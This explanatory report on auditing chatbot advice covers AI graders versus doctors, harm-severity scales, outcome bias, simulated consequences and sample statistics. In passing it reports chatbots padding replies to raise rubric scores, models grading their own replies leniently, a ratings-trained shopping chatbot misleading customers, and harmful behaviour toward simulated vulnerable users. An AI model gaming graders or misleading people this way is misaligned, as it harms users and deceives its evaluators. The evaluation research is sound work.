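GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score was 0.709, while doctors graded against other doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the criteria actually met that it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for "not met". A perfect grader would get 1, and one that guessed randomly but said "met" as often as the doctors did would get about 0.5.

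On the criteria compared, GPT-4.1 is roughly as good a substitute for a doctor in grading as another doctor would be. The comparison covered only the 34 consensus criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes as highly validated. Most of HealthBench's other criteria apply to a particular conversation, and the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

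### Length, the noise ceiling and HealthBench Professional

A long reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so a chatbot can raise its score by writing more. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. For every 500 characters over 2,000, a reply loses 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, or 1.47 points on the newer HealthBench Professional. Replies under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

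| Model | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

Astra's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, 1,185 over the limit, so the length adjustment deducts about 3.5 points (1.47 for every 500 characters over). On the original HealthBench, the adjustment changes which model comes first. GPT-5.5 scores higher than both newer models before the adjustment and lower than both after it. The adjustment reduces the benefit of padding, but it deducts just as many points when the extra 500 characters contain a warning about heart attacks.

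OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the most capable models, the point at which differences in score come mostly from inconsistent criteria and grading errors rather than the quality of the replies. The scores are consistent with this, since five OpenAI models fall within 2.5 points of each other on HealthBench after the adjustment but are spread over 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI also reports that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on the original did, but it gives no figures.

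However, scores would also bunch together if the models shared the same weaknesses, or if the doctors had asked for more than fits in a reply of reasonable length. OpenAI doesn't estimate where the ceiling lies. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult cases, Astra still scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing doctors pairs of replies from two models with nearly equal scores, without naming the models, would be a direct test. If the doctors consistently preferred one model's replies, the score would have missed a real difference.

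HealthBench Professional consists of 525 cases chosen from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) used it to test a medical system built by their company, TietAI. The system scored 62.7 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. An earlier version's scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 7.5 points. Either Gemini is a more lenient grader in general or it favours this system, which runs on Gemini models. The choice of grader can therefore change a score by more than Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, so scores from different graders can't be used to rank systems that close together.

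Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that test software can drop context the user has already given. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends a follow-up, such as asking for a table of permitted foods after naming a diet earlier. The standard test software passed on only the last message, so the system had to guess which diet the user meant. Passing on the whole conversation raised the overall score from 52.2 to 58.5 with GPT-5 as the grader. Scores on the other 410 cases barely changed, so the 115 affected cases must have gained about 29 points on average. An auditor who samples single messages from longer conversations would leave the grader without the same kind of context.

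Doctors' replies scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, less than half the points available under criteria that other doctors had written. The replies may have been poor, or the doctors may have included only what a busy colleague needs. A chatbot that outscores them meets more of the criteria, but that doesn't necessarily mean its advice would lead to better care.

### A legal examination with two sets of marks

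With HealthBench, the grader answers many small questions. A rubric with a few broad questions leaves the grader more room for error, as happened in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). The study tested three models on the Polish legal exam that selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a set of facts. The official examiners marked the three judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

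| Model | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners: use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o: use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners failed all three models, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The examiners' marks for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, and GPT-4o's differed by only five. The marks for language were much closer. Out of 10 points, the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3, and GPT-4o gave 8 to each.

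The examiners found citations of articles that do not exist and real articles applied to the wrong issue. The judgment written by GPT-4.1 also included a legal problem that was not in the case. The examiners admitted that the texts had looked convincing at first glance. GPT-4o's comments dealt mostly with surface features, and it seems to have given the texts credit for resembling real judgments.

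Three scripts and one older grader can't show how often this happens. The examiners probably knew that AI systems had written the texts, which may have made them stricter. But strictness can't explain the difference between 0 and 28, because whether an article of law exists doesn't depend on the examiner's judgment.

The wording of the criteria probably contributed. The 30 points for use of law depended on whether the judgment used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", so a grader had to work out which laws those were and check every citation. GPT-4o had the correct analysis, and in the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues an expert's answer greatly improved its marking of short answers. But a judgment several pages long can go wrong in many ways that a correct analysis doesn't list. An auditor could split the broad criterion into smaller ones, such as whether the judgment cites a particular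 article, and have the grader look up each citation separately.

### Nine chatbots in mental-health conversations

Doctors and an AI grader agreed more closely in Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. An AI model played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. It played each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude models then scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

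Scores for concerning behaviour were highest when the simulated user was prone to psychosis or mania, and rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Because a Claude model had done the grading, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the grader. Its average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 but was still the lowest. In a separate check, four models each gave milder scores to their own replies than other graders did.

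To validate the grader, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of how harmful the chatbot's behaviour was in 375 single exchanges. The correlation between the grader's ratings and a doctor's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

The conclusion depends on which clinicians gave the ratings and what they judged. Only ten of the 27 doctors disclosed a specialty (six general practitioners, three non-specialists and one anaesthetist), so it is unclear whether any psychiatrist took part. The doctors saw one exchange at a time and did not know the simulated user's vulnerability. The grader also scored those exchanges one at a time, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out the build-up over a conversation, which the study found to be important. A psychiatrist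 who had helped design the user profiles rated 270 whole conversations, and his agreement with the grader was higher, at 0.73 on a related measure. Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot and employs one of the study's lead researchers, funded the doctors' ratings.

A grader can agree with doctors more than doctors agree with each other simply because its ratings are more consistent. If doctors' ratings differ only through random error, a correlation of 0.41 between individual doctors implies that one doctor's ratings would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with the average of a very large panel. The grader's correlation of 0.49 with individual doctors implies a correlation of 0.49 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.77, with the same average. The grader would then be a better guide to the doctors' shared view than any one doctor, without knowing more about mental health. This calculation assumes that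 the doctors have a shared view.

### Reading disagreement between experts

If experts disagree because of fatigue, haste or a misread sentence, their errors tend to cancel out and the remedy is to ask more of them. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels:

Reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of experts on each panel and r is the correlation between two individual experts. If r is 0.41, as in the mental-health study, panels of two would have a reliability of 0.58, panels of five 0.78 and panels of ten 0.87.

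But a panel's average score can be reliable even when its members disagree about the standard. Suppose half of all doctors think a chatbot should send everyone with chest pain to hospital, and the other half think this would swamp hospitals with healthy people. If a reply recommended rest and listed warning signs, any large panel would split about evenly on it. The score would be close to 50% every time, which describes neither group's opinion. Doctors may also share a standard but imagine different patients, with one picturing the 24-year-old woman and another the 61-year-old man.

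An auditor can find out which explanation applies by collecting more evidence:

| What the auditor does | Random error | Missing facts | No agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same doctor again weeks later | Verdict often changes | Verdict may change with the patient imagined | Verdict stays the same |
| Adds the facts the user left out | Little effect | Disagreement falls | Little effect |
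| Lets doctors discuss their reasons | They notice slips and converge | They ask for the same facts | They understand each other and still differ |
| Has many doctors grade many cases | No lasting sides | Splits gather on vague cases | The same doctors side together |

The first of these checks has been done in pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies fell to 48% for borderline abnormalities. In another study, pathologists who saw such a biopsy a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest that much of the disagreement was random error. No doctor graded the same HealthBench case twice, so its data don't allow this comparison for chatbot advice.

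In a separate exercise, doctors had labelled HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or written ambiguously, compared with 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was unsettled and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Doctors apparently find it fairly easy to agree on a reply when there is no clear medical answer, perhaps because they agree that the AI should admit the uncertainty.

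This suggests that auditors could reduce disagreement by giving raters more context. But the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody supplied the missing facts and asked the doctors again, so the effect may partly come from something else about vague conversations, such as longer or more cautious replies.

The evidence against a simple split between strict and lenient doctors is stronger. The doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Doctors could still hold different standards on particular points. One might insist on ambulance warnings and tolerate jargon while another does the opposite, and the two would look equally strict overall. Such differences are mixed with random error in the 81.8% of variation that neither the doctor nor the criterion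 explains.

Until someone separates doctors' mistakes from their reasonable disagreements, an auditor should keep each doctor's verdict as well as the majority's. If six doctors in ten say that a reply meets a criterion and the grader sides with the other four, the grader is wrong only if those four are. Most of HealthBench has two doctors per case, so when they disagree there is no majority to compare the grader with.

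## Estimating the harm an answer could do

A reply can fail several rubric criteria without endangering anyone, so an auditor who wants to know how much damage it could do has to rate that separately. The rater imagines someone in the user's position following the answer and estimates:

1. the worst plausible result
2. how likely that result is if the person follows the advice
3. whether the damage can be undone
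4. who bears it

"Plausible" needs a cutoff, because even ordinary advice, such as a pancake recipe, could lead to a death in some unlikely case. An audit might ignore any result that would happen to fewer than one in 10,000 people who followed the advice. The table rates four invented answers, with invented likelihoods.

| Answer | Worst plausible result | Likelihood if followed | Can it be undone? | Who bears it |
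|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with a sore calf after a flight to rest | Death from a blood clot | 1 in 500 | No | The woman |
| Says cooked rice can stand out overnight | Three days of food poisoning | 1 in 50 | Yes | Everyone who eats it |
| Tells a tenant to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the boiler | Eviction | 1 in 10 | Partly | The tenant's household |
| Gives wrong instructions for refitting car brakes | Fatal crash | 1 in 1,000 | No | The driver, passengers and other road users |

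The likelihood of harm is usually the hardest part to estimate, and splitting it up makes it easier to check. Suppose 5% of people who describe a sore calf after a flight have a clot, and 4% of those with a clot die if they only rest. The chance that someone who describes this symptom will die if they only rest is then 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Raters who disagree about the total can see which of the two percentages they disagree about and look for published research on it.

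Raters estimate the likelihood of harm on the assumption that the person follows the advice. If a rater lowers it because hardly anyone refits their own brakes, the auditor will count the chance that someone follows the advice twice when multiplying the factors together.

Whether damage can be undone often depends on how soon someone notices it. Suppose the chatbot had told the woman to see a doctor if her leg started to swell. The worst result would still be death, but death would be less likely because she might get treatment in time.

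An answer may harm people who never saw it and so had no chance to spot the mistake. It may also do harm that a scale of injuries leaves out. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses several language models to rate medical answers on seven dimensions, including psychological harm, economic harm and loss of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues' severity levels for disempowerment also cover harm that leaves no injury.

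Rating only the worst result can put answers in the wrong order. The expected damage from following an answer depends on everything that might happen:

Expected damage if followed = Σ (likelihood of a result × size of its damage)

Here Σ sums over all the possible results. A 1-in-50 chance of three days' illness comes to an average of 0.06 days lost for each person who eats the rice. An answer that wasted one day for everyone who followed it, and did nothing worse, would do over 16 times as much harm per person on average, even though its worst result is milder.

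An auditor should also keep the four ratings separate instead of merging them into one score. Two raters might both give an answer 6 out of 10 for harm, one because of a remote chance of death and the other because of a likely rash. If new research showed that the deaths were rarer than previously thought, the auditor could correct a recorded likelihood but wouldn't know whether or how much to change a 6.

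### NOHARM's severity scale

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, rated the potential harm of medical advice one action at a time. They built their test as follows:

1. Doctors chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They altered details so that nobody could identify the patients.
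2. Eight language models generated good and bad courses of action for each case. Doctors merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test.
3. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9 for whether its benefits outweighed its harms.
4. AI systems wrote a plan for each case, and a grader checked which of the actions each plan included.

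The rating determines what counts as an error and how severe it is. Wu and colleagues apply the weights when they calculate an overall score.

| Doctors' rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Neither choice | None | ⅓ |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
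| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

In one published case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead more slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

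Researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of plans could have caused severe harm. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so auditors who looked only for bad recommendations would have missed most of them.

Part of that share comes from how the test works. Wu and colleagues found that the grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a system might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor. The test also requires a complete plan, but someone who asks a chatbot a single question may not want one.

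Other evidence suggests that dangerous omissions can cluster in particular topics. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2's answers averaged 3.2, while four of the five other models averaged 0.2 or less. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios in another group. An average over all topics would hide this gap, so an auditor needs to report severity by topic.

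NOHARM also compares the AI systems with doing nothing, which few audits do. A plan to do nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the worst AI system. This figure estimates the harm expected without the answer, which an auditor has to subtract from the harm expected with it. But doing nothing wasn't a realistic alternative for these patients, because each had a doctor who was already seeking advice.

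Wu and colleagues therefore also had 101 generalist doctors write plans, with and without AI help. The doctors scored higher with AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good suggestions from the AI. Even professionals follow such advice selectively, so a harm estimate that assumes people follow all of it describes an extreme case.

The severity ratings are less settled than they appear from the agreement figures. Wu and colleagues report that the doctors agreed on 95.5% of the actions judged appropriate or inappropriate, but any mix of ratings from 7 to 9 counted as agreement. Three doctors could "agree" even if one thought an omission mild and another severe. To guard against this, the researchers called an error severe only if all three doctors did. The grader's agreement with doctors, a kappa of 0.80, measures only how well it matched plans to actions and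 doesn't validate the severity ratings.

Under these weights, one severe error counts as much as 24 mild ones because that ratio kept the ranking of AI systems stable. Nobody measured whether a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading their harm rates as rates of real clinical events.

### What doctors learned from reviewing hospital records

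Doctors were estimating harm from written records long before chatbots existed. The best-known example is the Harvard Medical Practice Study. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports its findings from 30,121 records at 51 New York hospitals. Nurses and records analysts screened every record for signs of trouble, and two doctors independently reviewed each of the 7,743 records flagged. The doctors first judged whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, an injury caused by treatment rather than by the disease. They then judged whether the care had been negligent, meaning below the standard expected of doctors in that community.

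Adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays, and reviewers attributed 27.6% of those events to negligence. They did not consider the care negligent in the other cases, nearly three in four. For example, a patient may react badly to a drug that nobody knew they were sensitive to.

A team reviewed some of the records again to test the judgements. The last two columns can be calculated from each other with the formula for Cohen's kappa:

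Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Judgement | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did treatment injure the patient? | 89% | 0.61 | 72% |
| Was the care negligent? | 93% | 0.24 | 91% |

After correcting for chance, the reviewers agreed no better about negligence, although their raw agreement was higher. Negligence was rare, so two people who each picked about 5% of the records at random would have agreed on roughly 91% of them, mostly records that neither had picked. If two graders agree in 98% of conversations on whether an answer could kill someone, that figure can mislead an auditor for the same reason.

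Later researchers did not find these judgements much easier. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, had 14 doctors review 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals, and reported a reliability of only 0.34 for a pair of reviewers. The doctors estimated that 6.0% of the patients receiving active care would have left hospital alive with the best care. The estimate fell to 0.5%, a twelfth as many, when they counted only patients who would have lived another three months or more in good cognitive health.

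The Harvard method became the international benchmark, according to *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, but it has produced very different rates. In the studies compared by *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, between 3.2% and 16.6% of patients had an adverse event, with a median of 9.2%. Hospitals, definitions and reviewers' thoroughness all vary. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* found adverse events in 30% of 350 orthopaedic admissions by combining two review methods. The harm rate from an audit of AI answers likewise means little without the audit's definitions and its instructions to reviewers.

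Several of the Harvard study's methods would suit an audit of chatbots. The reviewers judged injury and quality of care separately. Supervisors rescreened 1% of the records and found that the original screening had caught 89% of those it should have. The researchers also looked for missing records in six hospitals. They recovered 154 of 326 and found adverse events in 2.5% of those recovered, a somewhat lower rate than in the main sample. An auditor usually can't recover conversations that users have deleted, so can't check whether they differ from the rest.

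The main difference is that a hospital record usually contains the outcome, though the outcome may be in a different record from the mistake. Of the 1,133 adverse events that the Harvard rates are based on, 486 (43%) occurred during outpatient care or a hospital stay before the sampled one, and came to light only later. A chatbot transcript resembles the earlier record because it may contain the mistake without the outcome.

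Brennan and colleagues considered hospital records a poor source of information about negligence that does not injure anyone, so they counted only negligence that did. A transcript audit, by contrast, can find careless answers whether or not they hurt anyone.

### Medication errors that hurt nobody

Medication errors come closer to wrong answers from a chatbot, because hospitals can detect them even when the patient is unharmed. Many hospitals grade them with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a group of American health organisations:

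| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | The patient suffered temporary harm and needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
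| G | The patient suffered permanent harm |
| H | Staff had to intervene to keep the patient alive |
| I | The patient died |

Categories from E onwards require only that the error may have contributed to the harm. An auditor could use the same categories for chatbot answers, with "reached the patient" meaning that the user acted on the advice. But if the auditor has only the transcript, the answer about the sore calf could belong anywhere from B to I.

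The index also can't replace a rating of potential harm. If a pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose before anyone takes it, the error is in category B along with a harmless misprint.

Rating the harm an error could do is useful because it narrows the search to errors that are more likely to have hurt someone. In *Relationship between Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, Bates and colleagues (1995) found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders at a hospital. Five of the errors injured a patient, and another 35 could have. One in eight of these 40 dangerous errors therefore injured a patient, compared with about one in 100 of all errors.

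Applying the hospital's 0.9% to the 20,000 seriously wrong answers in the earlier invented example gives about 190 injuries, but that figure is little better than a guess. The 0.9% is based on only five injuries, so the true share at this one hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%. The share could be higher for chatbot answers. More than half of the hospital's errors were missing doses, which are often minor, and staff had chances to catch the dangerous ones, while a person alone with a chatbot has no pharmacist checking the reply. The share could also be lower, because chatbot users can ignore what they read, while hospital patients mostly take what the nurse gives them.

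### Why a bad ending makes advice look worse

In the Harvard study, the reviewers blamed negligence for 22.2% of adverse events that caused less than a month of disability, 34.4% of those that caused permanent total disability and 51.3% of those that caused death. Worse care may cause worse injuries, but the reviewers also knew how each case had ended, and a death may have made them judge the care more strictly.

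Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart disease. The students read that 8% of patients die from the operation. They rated the decision more highly if they then read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died. Since they already knew the odds, they learned nothing new from the outcome about whether the doctor had chosen well. Outcomes affected the ratings even though students who were asked said that outcomes should not.

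Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

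Those effects are about as large as the 29-point gap between brief disabilities and deaths in the Harvard study. Outcome bias could therefore explain much of that gap, but the two studies covered different questions and different kinds of care, so its exact share is unknown.

A rater can legitimately change a grade after a bad outcome if the outcome reveals something the adviser should have known. A rater who had never heard of clots after long flights would learn from the woman's death that the chatbot had overlooked a real danger. But the danger would have been just as real if she had survived, and a rater who already knew about clots should give the answer the same grade either way.

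An auditor who starts from injuries can be misled even without any bias. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people reasonable advice that ends in injury for one in 1,000, and gives 1,000 people careless advice that ends in injury for one in 100. There will be 100 injuries after reasonable advice and ten after careless advice. An investigator who looked only at the injured would see ten reasonable answers for every careless one, even though the careless advice was ten times as dangerous.

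Even a mistake can be reasonable. In the Harvard study's second report, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) traced 58% of adverse events to errors in management, but attributed only about half of those to negligence. Outcomes are the right measure of damage, but a poor guide to whether a particular piece of advice was reasonable when the adviser gave it. Rates of outcomes are more informative. If one kind of advice was followed by harm in one in 100 people, and another in one in 1,000 similar people, that would be strong evidence that the first kind is worse.

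An auditor who knows the outcomes should therefore have raters grade each answer before they learn what happened. AI graders may have the same bias. The auditor can test for it with Caplan's design by adding a good ending to half the copies of a conversation and a bad ending to the other half, then comparing the grades.

### Showing raters a simulated result

When nobody knows the real outcome, researchers can simulate one. Many chatbots are trained on people's ratings of their replies, usually given before anyone has acted on the replies, and this can reward a chatbot for making people optimistic. To address this problem, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequence of a reply and proposes showing it to raters before they rate the reply.

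Liang and colleagues used a shopping chatbot for their main test. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses from three options whose features only the chatbot can see. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened following the purchase. A language model played the customer, ran the simulation and gave the ratings.

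They then tried both versions on 200 people. Each person talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The researchers also scored each choice: −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option's.

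| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an auditor looking for signs of satisfaction in the transcripts would have found nothing wrong with the first chatbot. On average, its customers would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen.

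The method works only if the simulation ignores what the chatbot claimed. If a chatbot falsely said that a television had 8K resolution and the simulation treated that as true, the simulated buyer would be delighted. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the reward for misleading people, as long as its errors don't depend on the chatbot's replies. That is enough for training, but an auditor who wants to know how much harm an answer would do also needs the simulator to be accurate.

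Showing raters the outcome in the shopping test carries little risk of the bias that Baron and Hershey found, because the outcome doesn't depend on luck. The product either had the feature or lacked it when the chatbot replied, and the chatbot had the list, so the result exposes a false statement. Medical advice is different, because one simulated patient with a sore calf might die and the next 499 might be fine. Raters would need to see the full range of simulated results and how often each occurred, rather than a single outcome.

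### Following financial advice for a lifetime

Some advice does its damage slowly, and a rater who reads one answer may find nothing wrong with it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice on saving and investing every year from the age of 22. They collected prompts from a survey of 1,000 American adults, of whom 952 passed the quality checks. For each simulated person and year, the simulation then goes through these steps:

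1. It picks a prompt by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the prompt.
3. A second model turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation draws that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, then starts the next year with the new balances.

The advice was mostly good by the standards of economic theory. Almost everyone in the simulation had savings of more than $10,000 by age 30, while more than a fifth of survey respondents in every age group had less than that. People who followed the advice put most of their risky investments into diversified funds and held a smaller share in stocks after about age 45.

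The simulation also exposed a weakness that would be easy to miss in a transcript, because telling someone who has just lost a job to spend less sounds prudent. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice led them to cut spending by a similar proportion. But they had substantial savings, and in the economic model someone in their position would draw on those savings and barely reduce spending.

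Small differences between answers also added up. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that following the advice given in response to prompts by people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at 60 than following the advice given to those with high literacy. This comparison held income and investment returns equal, so the gap reflects the prompts and the advice they produced. The gap between people without and with experience of asking AI for financial advice was nearly $100,000.

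Both simulations replace unknown facts with assumptions:

| | Shopping chatbot | Lifetime of financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Choose one of three products or none | Follow the advice exactly, every year |
| How results arise | From a complete list of product features | From past American incomes, job changes and market returns |
| What counts as a good result | A product that meets one requirement, at a low price | Saving and investing in line with economic theory |
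| What is left out | Effects that appear long after the purchase | Borrowing, housing and insurance decisions |

The simulation leaves out borrowing, which matters because "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the respondents' prompts. If a chatbot told someone with credit card debt at 25% interest to buy shares, the simulation could not measure the loss.

The assumption about follow-through matters even more. In the lifetime simulation, almost everyone came to own stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated that if respondents followed the advice just once, the share who owned stocks would rise by only 5–10 percentage points. They stress that their results describe the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane told Vereckey that little is known about whether people act on what the chatbots tell them.

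Assuming that people follow advice perfectly can also make sensible advice look excessive. GPT-5.2 recommended saving more than the economic model could justify with realistic preferences. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high target might partly make up for people's tendency to fall short. Suppose someone ought to save 12% of their income, and the chatbot recommends 20%. The simulation would count this as a mistake, but a person who managed only three-fifths of the recommended amount would save 12%. Running the simulation at several levels of follow-through would show whether the advice is harmful at all of them or only when people follow it exactly.

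## Turning flags in a sample into a rate

An auditor has to turn the flagged conversations in a sample into a rate, such as "one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice". That rate depends on what the auditor counts, which conversations they sample and how often the grader is mistaken. These factors matter most when the problem is rare, because even a good grader's false flags can then outnumber the real cases.

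### What to count

Suppose 1,000 people each have five conversations with a chatbot in a week and get four answers in each conversation. Of those 20,000 answers, 40 are dangerous.

| Rate | Each dangerous answer goes to a different person | Two people get all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of conversations | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of users | 4% | 0.2% |

The share of users is usually the most relevant rate for harm because it shows how many people were exposed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. The rate for users is higher because someone who sends many messages in a week is counted if just one of them shows such signs.

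A rate per user also depends on the period it covers. The share of users who showed these signs over a year would still be 0.07% if they were the same people every week, but about 3.6% if they were different people each week.

A few long conversations can dominate a rate per message. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Its 47 conversations with one such chatbot, Replika, averaged 564 messages, but half had 30 or fewer. A rate per message would mostly describe a handful of people. Sampling conversations at random also overrepresents heavy users, so an auditor who wants a rate per user should sample users.

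### Random samples and the rule of three

A random sample represents the traffic fairly but contains few rare cases. If 0.1% of conversations are dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 will contain three of them on average, and one such sample in 20 will contain none. The chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − rate)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for the rate gives the rule of three:

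Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

An auditor who finds no cases in 3,000 conversations therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 dangerous conversations per million. Ruling out 0.01% would take 30,000 conversations without a case. The rule also assumes that whoever reads the conversations recognises every case.

The textbook margin of error doesn't work when a sample contains no cases, because it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved that the problem never occurs. *Position* (2025) compared ways of calculating intervals for small AI evaluations and found that textbook intervals are unreliable in many settings, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals remain reliable. For no cases in 3,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.13%. It extends a little further than the rule of three because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the top end instead of 5%.

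### Enriched samples and first screens

An auditor can find more wrong or harmful answers by sampling suspicious conversations more often. Suppose a quick screen, such as a keyword search, marks 2,000 of 100,000 conversations as suspicious. Human raters then read 1,000 of the marked conversations and 1,000 of the others.

| | Marked by the screen | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 |
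| Dangerous conversations | 80 | 20 |
| Conversations the raters read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous ones they find, on average | 40 | 0.2 |
| Number that each one found represents | 2 | 98 |

About 2% of the conversations that the raters read are dangerous, which is 20 times the true rate. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each dangerous conversation by the number of conversations it represents. On average, the raters find 40 dangerous conversations with a weight of 2 and 0.2 with a weight of 98. The weighted total is then 40 × 2 + 0.2 × 98, or about 100, which matches the true total.

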